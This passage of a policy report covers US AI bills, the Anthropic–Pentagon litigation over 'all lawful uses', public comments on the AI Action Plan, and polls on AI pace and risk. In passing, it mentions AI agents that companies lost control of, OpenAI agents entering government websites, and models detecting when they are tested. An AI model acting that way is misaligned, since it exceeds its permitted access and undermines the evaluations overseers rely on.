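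The complaint is strongest for ordinary products and weaker for catastrophic risks, where some excess caution may be justified. It also depends on companies' opposite incentives being roughly right, which is hard to believe after a summer in which several companies lost control of their own agents.

Open-weight developers have their own reasons to object. Under SAFE's liability rule, a company that published its weights might have to pay for the actions of copies it cannot see or switch off, a concern similar to one that critics raised about California's SB 1047. Congress could limit this liability by making the developer responsible only for the version it released. MONITOR's approval requirement also raises a constitutional question. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded federal judges that his encryption code was speech and that the government could not make him get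 a licence before publishing it. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers model weights, which are lists of numbers that no human can read. Supporters of the requirement can answer that approval matters most for open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release.

### The 18-month wait

People who support SAFE have the opposite worry. Most of its requirements would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. If the president signed it in April 2027, those requirements would begin in October 2028. In September 2026, Amodei feared a catastrophe within six to twelve months. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, so by the time the testing rules applied, models as capable as the closed ones available when the bill passed would probably have been free to download for most of a year.

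The delay is justified on practical grounds, because CAISI would need time to hire and clear evaluators and write standards, and companies would need time to comply. Requiring tests before anyone can run them would discredit the law. But some duties need less preparation. Illinois begins requiring incident reports a year before it requires audits, and Congress could likewise require reports and access for evaluators immediately and set detailed standards later.

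SAFE does give the Commerce Secretary emergency power to halt a model almost immediately. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, the power covers only models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". For the first year and a half, the Secretary would have to spot that danger without the mandatory tests. The Secretary would rely on voluntary testing, whistleblowers and news reports, so an emergency order might come after the model had caused harm.

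The 18 months also cannot start until a bill passes. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce all three again. Beyer was still asking experts for comments on SAFE when he and his co-sponsors published the outline in November.

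## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company may stop the government from using its model in ways that the law allows. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, won the latest court ruling. The judges ruled on how officials had treated Anthropic, and nobody asked them whether the disputed uses were acceptable.

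### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose and attack targets by itself.

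That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, officials can already buy many Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them with other data to profile nearly everyone.

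Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. So the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who could rule them out. Neither side fully explained its position. If the Pentagon wanted neither use, the restrictions would hardly have limited it. If Anthropic's only concern about weapons was reliability, a better model would remove that concern, yet the company also said that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

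On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

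The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The government retreated from this in court, where Justice Department lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

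Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. In a four-page memo giving the reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a contract.

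### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures challenged in her court. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation made under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges were reluctant to manage how the military buys AI during an active conflict.

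Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into Claude, and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It still argued that officials could not trust Anthropic, relying heavily on the company's public criticism. Lin found that officials had punished the company for protected speech and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

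Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
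| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as interference | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Hearing | Officials owed Anthropic one beforehand | One afterwards was enough |
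| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the wording of the two laws can't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech, because both designations rested largely on the Michael memo. The memo contains complaints about both the contract terms and the press coverage, so each court could find support in it. The free speech question is what officials would have done if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin also judged the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which are harder to describe as procurement decisions than a signed determination.

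### Whether training a model counts as manipulating it

The majority mainly argued that Anthropic decides what Claude will and won't do. It trains restrictions into the model, and these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes only one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

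Anthropic answered that once it delivers a model to the military, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. This evidence came from Anthropic's own staff, but the government did not rebut it in California. The appeals judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

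There is a real danger behind this argument, because a developer that can train a model to refuse surveillance could also train one to favour the developer's own interests. Tests might not reveal this, since some models can detect when they are being tested. But every AI company shapes its models through training, so on the majority's reading they could all be supply-chain risks. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not remove a company's ability to interfere. The government made the same point in California, where it said it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed.

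Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In the same way, a rule against stealing, forging or otherwise altering library records would not normally apply to a librarian who openly corrects one. She thought Congress did not mean the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The wording also gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary".

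The 2018 law also requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each possible use of Claude. If courts apply the test this leniently, it will seldom restrain anyone. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### The request for a rehearing

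On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's statements describe different threats.

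The request was still pending in mid-November. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) said that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

A win might come too late to restore Anthropic's place as a Pentagon supplier. By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

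### Who should be able to refuse

People who put competition first argue that armed forces cannot depend on a supplier's permission in battle. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is a serious defect, because an officer facing a missile attack may have only minutes. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that takes on critical military work and then reserves control over lawful uses.

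This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. It is a weaker reason to label the company a security threat, which goes well beyond ending a contract. The competitive side could also lose if the best developers decide that military contracts are too dangerous to sign. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment on the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA, warns of more uncertainty for contractors. Retired senior officers, former service secretaries, the former defence secretary Leon Panetta and Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon.

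Advocates of precaution think a developer must be able to refuse dangerous uses, because it knows best how its model fails. A small error rate can be disastrous in a weapon. Suppose that 2% of the vehicles in an area are military, and that a model classifies vehicles of both kinds correctly 99% of the time. If it attacks every vehicle it identifies as military, the civilian share of its targets is

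(0.98 × 0.01) ÷ (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 33%.

Soldiers make such mistakes too, and the Pentagon can measure error rates for itself. The larger problem for the precautionary side is that one company's refusal may only lead the Pentagon to another supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's relationship with it collapsed. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information later published, but he was criticising a rival that had just won the work.

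The democratic orientation supports arguments on both sides. Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Civilian control of the military means control by people voters can remove, and nobody elected Amodei. If a company could veto wars it disliked, it could block one that most citizens supported.

But the government's lawyers can decide in secret what counts as "lawful". For years the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under an interpretation of the law that the public had never seen. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and a federal appeals court held in 2015 that the law did not authorise it. In such cases, a company's refusal can protect citizens before any judge or voter knows they need it. Citizens still depend on the company's goodwill, as the servant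 in Pettit's example depends on a kind master.

There is more agreement among democrats about the punishment. Officials may choose their suppliers, but if they can cripple a company for criticising them, other companies will keep quiet and voters will learn less. Calvert (2026) made a similar complaint after the California ruling and called the security allegations flimsy in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute.

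Supporters of open models can argue that the Pentagon's problem was its dependence on a supplier. With an open-weight model on its own machines, the military could retrain the model itself and would not need a supplier for the next version. Anthropic could already neither monitor nor disable the version of Claude that the military used, but the military still relied on the company for retraining and new versions. However, an open model also removes the supplier's ability to restrict its use. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on one.

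### What a statute could settle

Anthropic's contract could bind only the Pentagon and Anthropic. The contract's two limits never applied to OpenAI's models, and a later chief executive of Anthropic could give them up. The courts could decide whether officials had followed existing law, but they had no authority to write rules for autonomous weapons. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate these weapons either, because it excludes defence, as Constantin points out.

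Congress could set limits that apply to every model the government uses, whoever made it. A Pentagon directive already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it. A statute could name who must approve an attack, specify what that person must know first, and require a record that inspectors can check. It could also require agencies to get a warrant before using AI to combine purchased data about Americans in bulk. Much of this work is classified, so the inspectors would need security clearances.

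Congress could also limit the supply-chain label to companies that deceive the government or work for a hostile power, and let officials drop any other company through ordinary procurement. In return, it could require developers to disclose every restriction they train into a military model and to keep supporting the current version for a fixed period. That would address much of the majority's concern about new versions without treating an open disagreement as sabotage.

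Legislators might decide to permit the uses that Anthropic refused. The company could still decline to sell Claude for them, but it could no longer argue that the law had failed to keep up with the technology.

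## Who holds these positions: a public consultation and opinion polls

Anthropic refused two military uses of its model and asked for tighter chip controls on China, so it takes both precautionary and competitive positions. A public consultation in 2025 and later opinion polls suggest that such mixtures are common.

### 10,068 comments on the Action Plan

On 6 February 2025 the White House science office asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It took comments until 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), examines 45 of the comments closely and uses a language model to sort the full set. The 45 came from 16 large technology companies, five smaller ones, four venture capital investors, six industry associations, three companies outside technology, and 11 academic bodies,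 advocacy groups and think tanks.

For the full set, the team used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to label each comment with the type of person or organisation that wrote it, and with a main and a secondary "worldview" from a list of six. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on the type of organisation about 99% of the time, but on the worldview only about 85%. At that rate, switching models would have changed the worldview label on more than 1,400 comments. The team tightened its instructions after the trial, which probably helped, but two models can agree and both be wrong. Other people can check the labels, because the team published them and IFP built a searchable database of recommendations from the same comments.

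Gemini also discarded 485 comments as unserious, off topic or too vague. One said that "AI has no place in the future of America", which expresses a clear opinion even though it is poor policy advice. If many of the discarded comments were like this, the remaining ones make the public look slightly friendlier to AI than it was.

Of the 9,583 comments left, 16 came from large technology companies and 249 from smaller ones and investors. The other 9,318 went into a group called "civil society". An average for that group means very little because it combines private individuals, charities, universities, governments and trade associations with companies such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase.

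### How the six worldviews map onto the six orientations

| Worldview | Nearest orientation | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist (speed and deregulation) | Competitive | Some want fewer rules for the sake of start-ups, whatever China does |
| National security hawk (AI as a strategic asset) | Competitive | Members disagree about open models |
| Safety advocate (catastrophic risk) | Precautionary | Includes Intel, which mostly asked for secure hardware |
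| Public interest AI (rights and inclusion) | Democratic | Also covers copyright and privacy |
| Responsible AI advocate (fairness and transparency) | Democratic, capacity-based | Companies in it prefer voluntary standards |
| Open AI innovator (open models and data) | Open | Also covers open data and cross-border data transfers |

The coordination-based orientation has no equivalent label. A respondent who asked for a treaty with China would have been given another one, probably "safety advocate". Anthropic did propose agreements between governments, but their purpose was to stop chip smuggling. The consultation was about American leadership in AI, so supporters of a treaty may not have thought it worth responding.

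There is no capacity category either, although Microsoft wanted proper funding for NIST and Anthropic wanted to keep the government's AI testing institute. Carvão and colleagues report broad agreement on "capacity building", but by this they mostly mean energy, data centres and training for workers, which would give the country more AI without making officials better at checking it.

The two competitive labels, accelerationist and hawkish, are hard to separate. The instructions to Gemini listed "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase but classified comments about American leadership in a global race as hawkish. Treating the two as one group is safer.

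### What each group asked for

Large technology companies wanted American leadership and mostly light regulation, but they disagreed on much else. Carvão and colleagues class OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationists. Microsoft and IBM emphasized trust and documentation more, though IBM preferred voluntary assessments to compulsory outside audits. Anthropic was almost alone in pressing for safety rules. It wanted compulsory tests for national security dangers if there was evidence that models posed them.

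Venture capital investors opposed regulation most strongly. True Ventures called compulsory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups", and Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who misuse AI and leave developers alone until there was evidence of harm.

National university associations wrote about American competitiveness and closer work with industry, while a democracy research group at Harvard warned that AI could manipulate voters. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for bias audits with legal force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted public comment before agencies buy AI systems. Another 463 comments in the civil society group received only one valid label because they made no detailed recommendations. Most were hostile to AI. Many called training on copyrighted work theft, and some wanted development to stop.

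The close reading is good evidence that organisations mix orientations. Meta appears as an accelerationist, an open innovator and a hawk, and Anthropic as a safety advocate and a hawk. The automatic labels are much weaker evidence, because Gemini was instructed to find two worldviews in every comment.

Organisations with the same first concern can also want opposite policies. Meta and Anthropic both based their arguments on rivalry with China, but Meta wanted to export open models so that American technical standards would spread, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on the weights of some powerful models.

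Organisations also tailor their comments to the reader. Anyone hoping to persuade an administration that has asked about American leadership will mention China, so the comments probably overstate how many companies put competition first. Positions also change. OpenAI warned in March 2025 that layers of state law would slow innovation, and 20 months later it was asking for limits on superintelligence.

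The plan, released in July 2025, gave industry most of what it wanted, including faster permits, support for open models and pressure on states with strict AI laws, though not full preemption. Anthropic got tighter chip controls and government testing, but the testing was voluntary. Civil rights groups, which had asked for enforceable bias audits, did worst. The White House decided instead to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's guidance on AI risk. The plan did not address copyright, but at its launch President Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learn from.

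This doesn't prove that companies' letters shaped the plan. In January, before anyone had written in, Trump had ordered the removal of barriers to American AI leadership, so the administration and the companies may have agreed from the start.

### Polls on the speed of AI development

Carvão and colleagues call the comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". They can't be, because people chose whether to write. Pollsters who pick people at random learn more about the public from a much smaller number. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error on a share p is about

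1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

For a random sample of 2,140 people and a share of 50%, the standard formula gives a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. A poll of that size by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC had a margin of 2.9 points, probably because the pollsters weighted some answers more heavily to match the population. No such formula works for a sample of volunteers.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC poll. The table compares it with polls by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*), Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and Fox News (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and with a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One Quinnipiac result comes from International Business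 Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

| Poll | When | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly, or are you not sure? | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
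| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Which of four options on pace is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025 | Adults | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds do |
| Fox News (Balara) | 12–15 December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80%, 20% |
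| Quinnipiac (International Business Times) | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | Is safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation more important? | 81%, 14% |

The AP-NORC poll took place just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites, but the news can't explain much of the result, because Pew had found nearly the same share in February. The less common answers vary more. When Pew let people say they were not sure, 16% did, and hardly anyone said AI was moving too slowly.

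Support for stopping depends far more on how the question is asked. Nearly two-thirds accepted a pause when the Future of Life Institute proposed one, but only 30% chose to stop when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. Concern about AI rose in the year between the two polls, so the lower figure probably doesn't mean that people had turned against stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Amodei's pacing proposal therefore seems closer to most Americans' first choice than an indefinite ban does.

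### Fear, excitement and where people live

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% "very" and 35% "somewhat"). This is a low bar, since a person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely. But The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a differently worded poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, so the worry isn't just a product of Quinnipiac's wording.

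CBS News found that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is close to the fear behind the pacing proposals. But when Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting by themselves. The subject is becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern about extinction rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it stayed at about 45% among conservatives.

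In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys on AI in general, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, with samples of 1,320 to 3,488 adults. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because these can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew found 3% with a random sample.

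More people were negative than positive in all five polls, but the size of the gap varied a lot. Pew asked in June whether people were more concerned or more excited, and 52% said concerned, 9% said excited and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Depending on which poll they cite, a company could claim that a third of Americans welcome AI and a critic could claim that almost none do.

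Americans are unusual in this. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The worried countries were Western (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). A government that asks others to join a slowdown may be asking leaders whose voters want AI sooner.

### Safety or staying ahead of China

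People who rate each goal separately can favour all of them. In the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. If the second figure was 45%, the share who said both must be at least

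80% + 45% − 100% = 25%.

So at least a quarter of American adults held both a precautionary and a competitive priority, and the share could be as high as 45%.

Fox News asked voters to choose between developing AI carefully and racing ahead of countries like China, and four in five chose careful development. Quinnipiac got almost the same split without mentioning China, which suggests that the rivalry changes few minds. But neither pollster told people what the country might lose by being careful, and a voter could easily choose careful development while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway. Pollsters could pose a harder choice by asking whether voters would still prefer careful development if it meant that China would take the lead for a year.

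### Who should make the rules

Most Americans think the government should do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 65% said that government had done too little, including 53% of Republicans. Polls differ on who should lead, so both advocates and opponents of preemption can cite figures that help their case. When Annenberg asked respondents to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% chose the federal government. A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered more options, and voters split between the technology industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%).

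It is odd that the industry came first, since 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Perhaps some voters trust officials even less. Fox News reported that in January 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Yet *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in May nearly eight in ten called federal action extremely or very urgent. Doubt about the government's ability to regulate AI is roughly the worry behind the capacity-based orientation, although some of these voters would doubt its ability to regulate anything.

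Polls are less informative about the coordination-based and open orientations. The Future of Life Institute found that people most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies to decide how advanced AI develops. This is some support for coordination, but scientists can't commit countries to a treaty. Pollsters seldom ask about open-weight models, and many people would have to form an opinion on the spot.

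Answering a poll also takes no commitment. Someone who spends an evening writing to the White House cares about AI, whereas a person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may never think about it again. Analysts doubted that the issue decided many votes in November. Pollsters can test commitment by asking whether people would still support a policy if it had a drawback. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would have seen the slowdown as a benefit.
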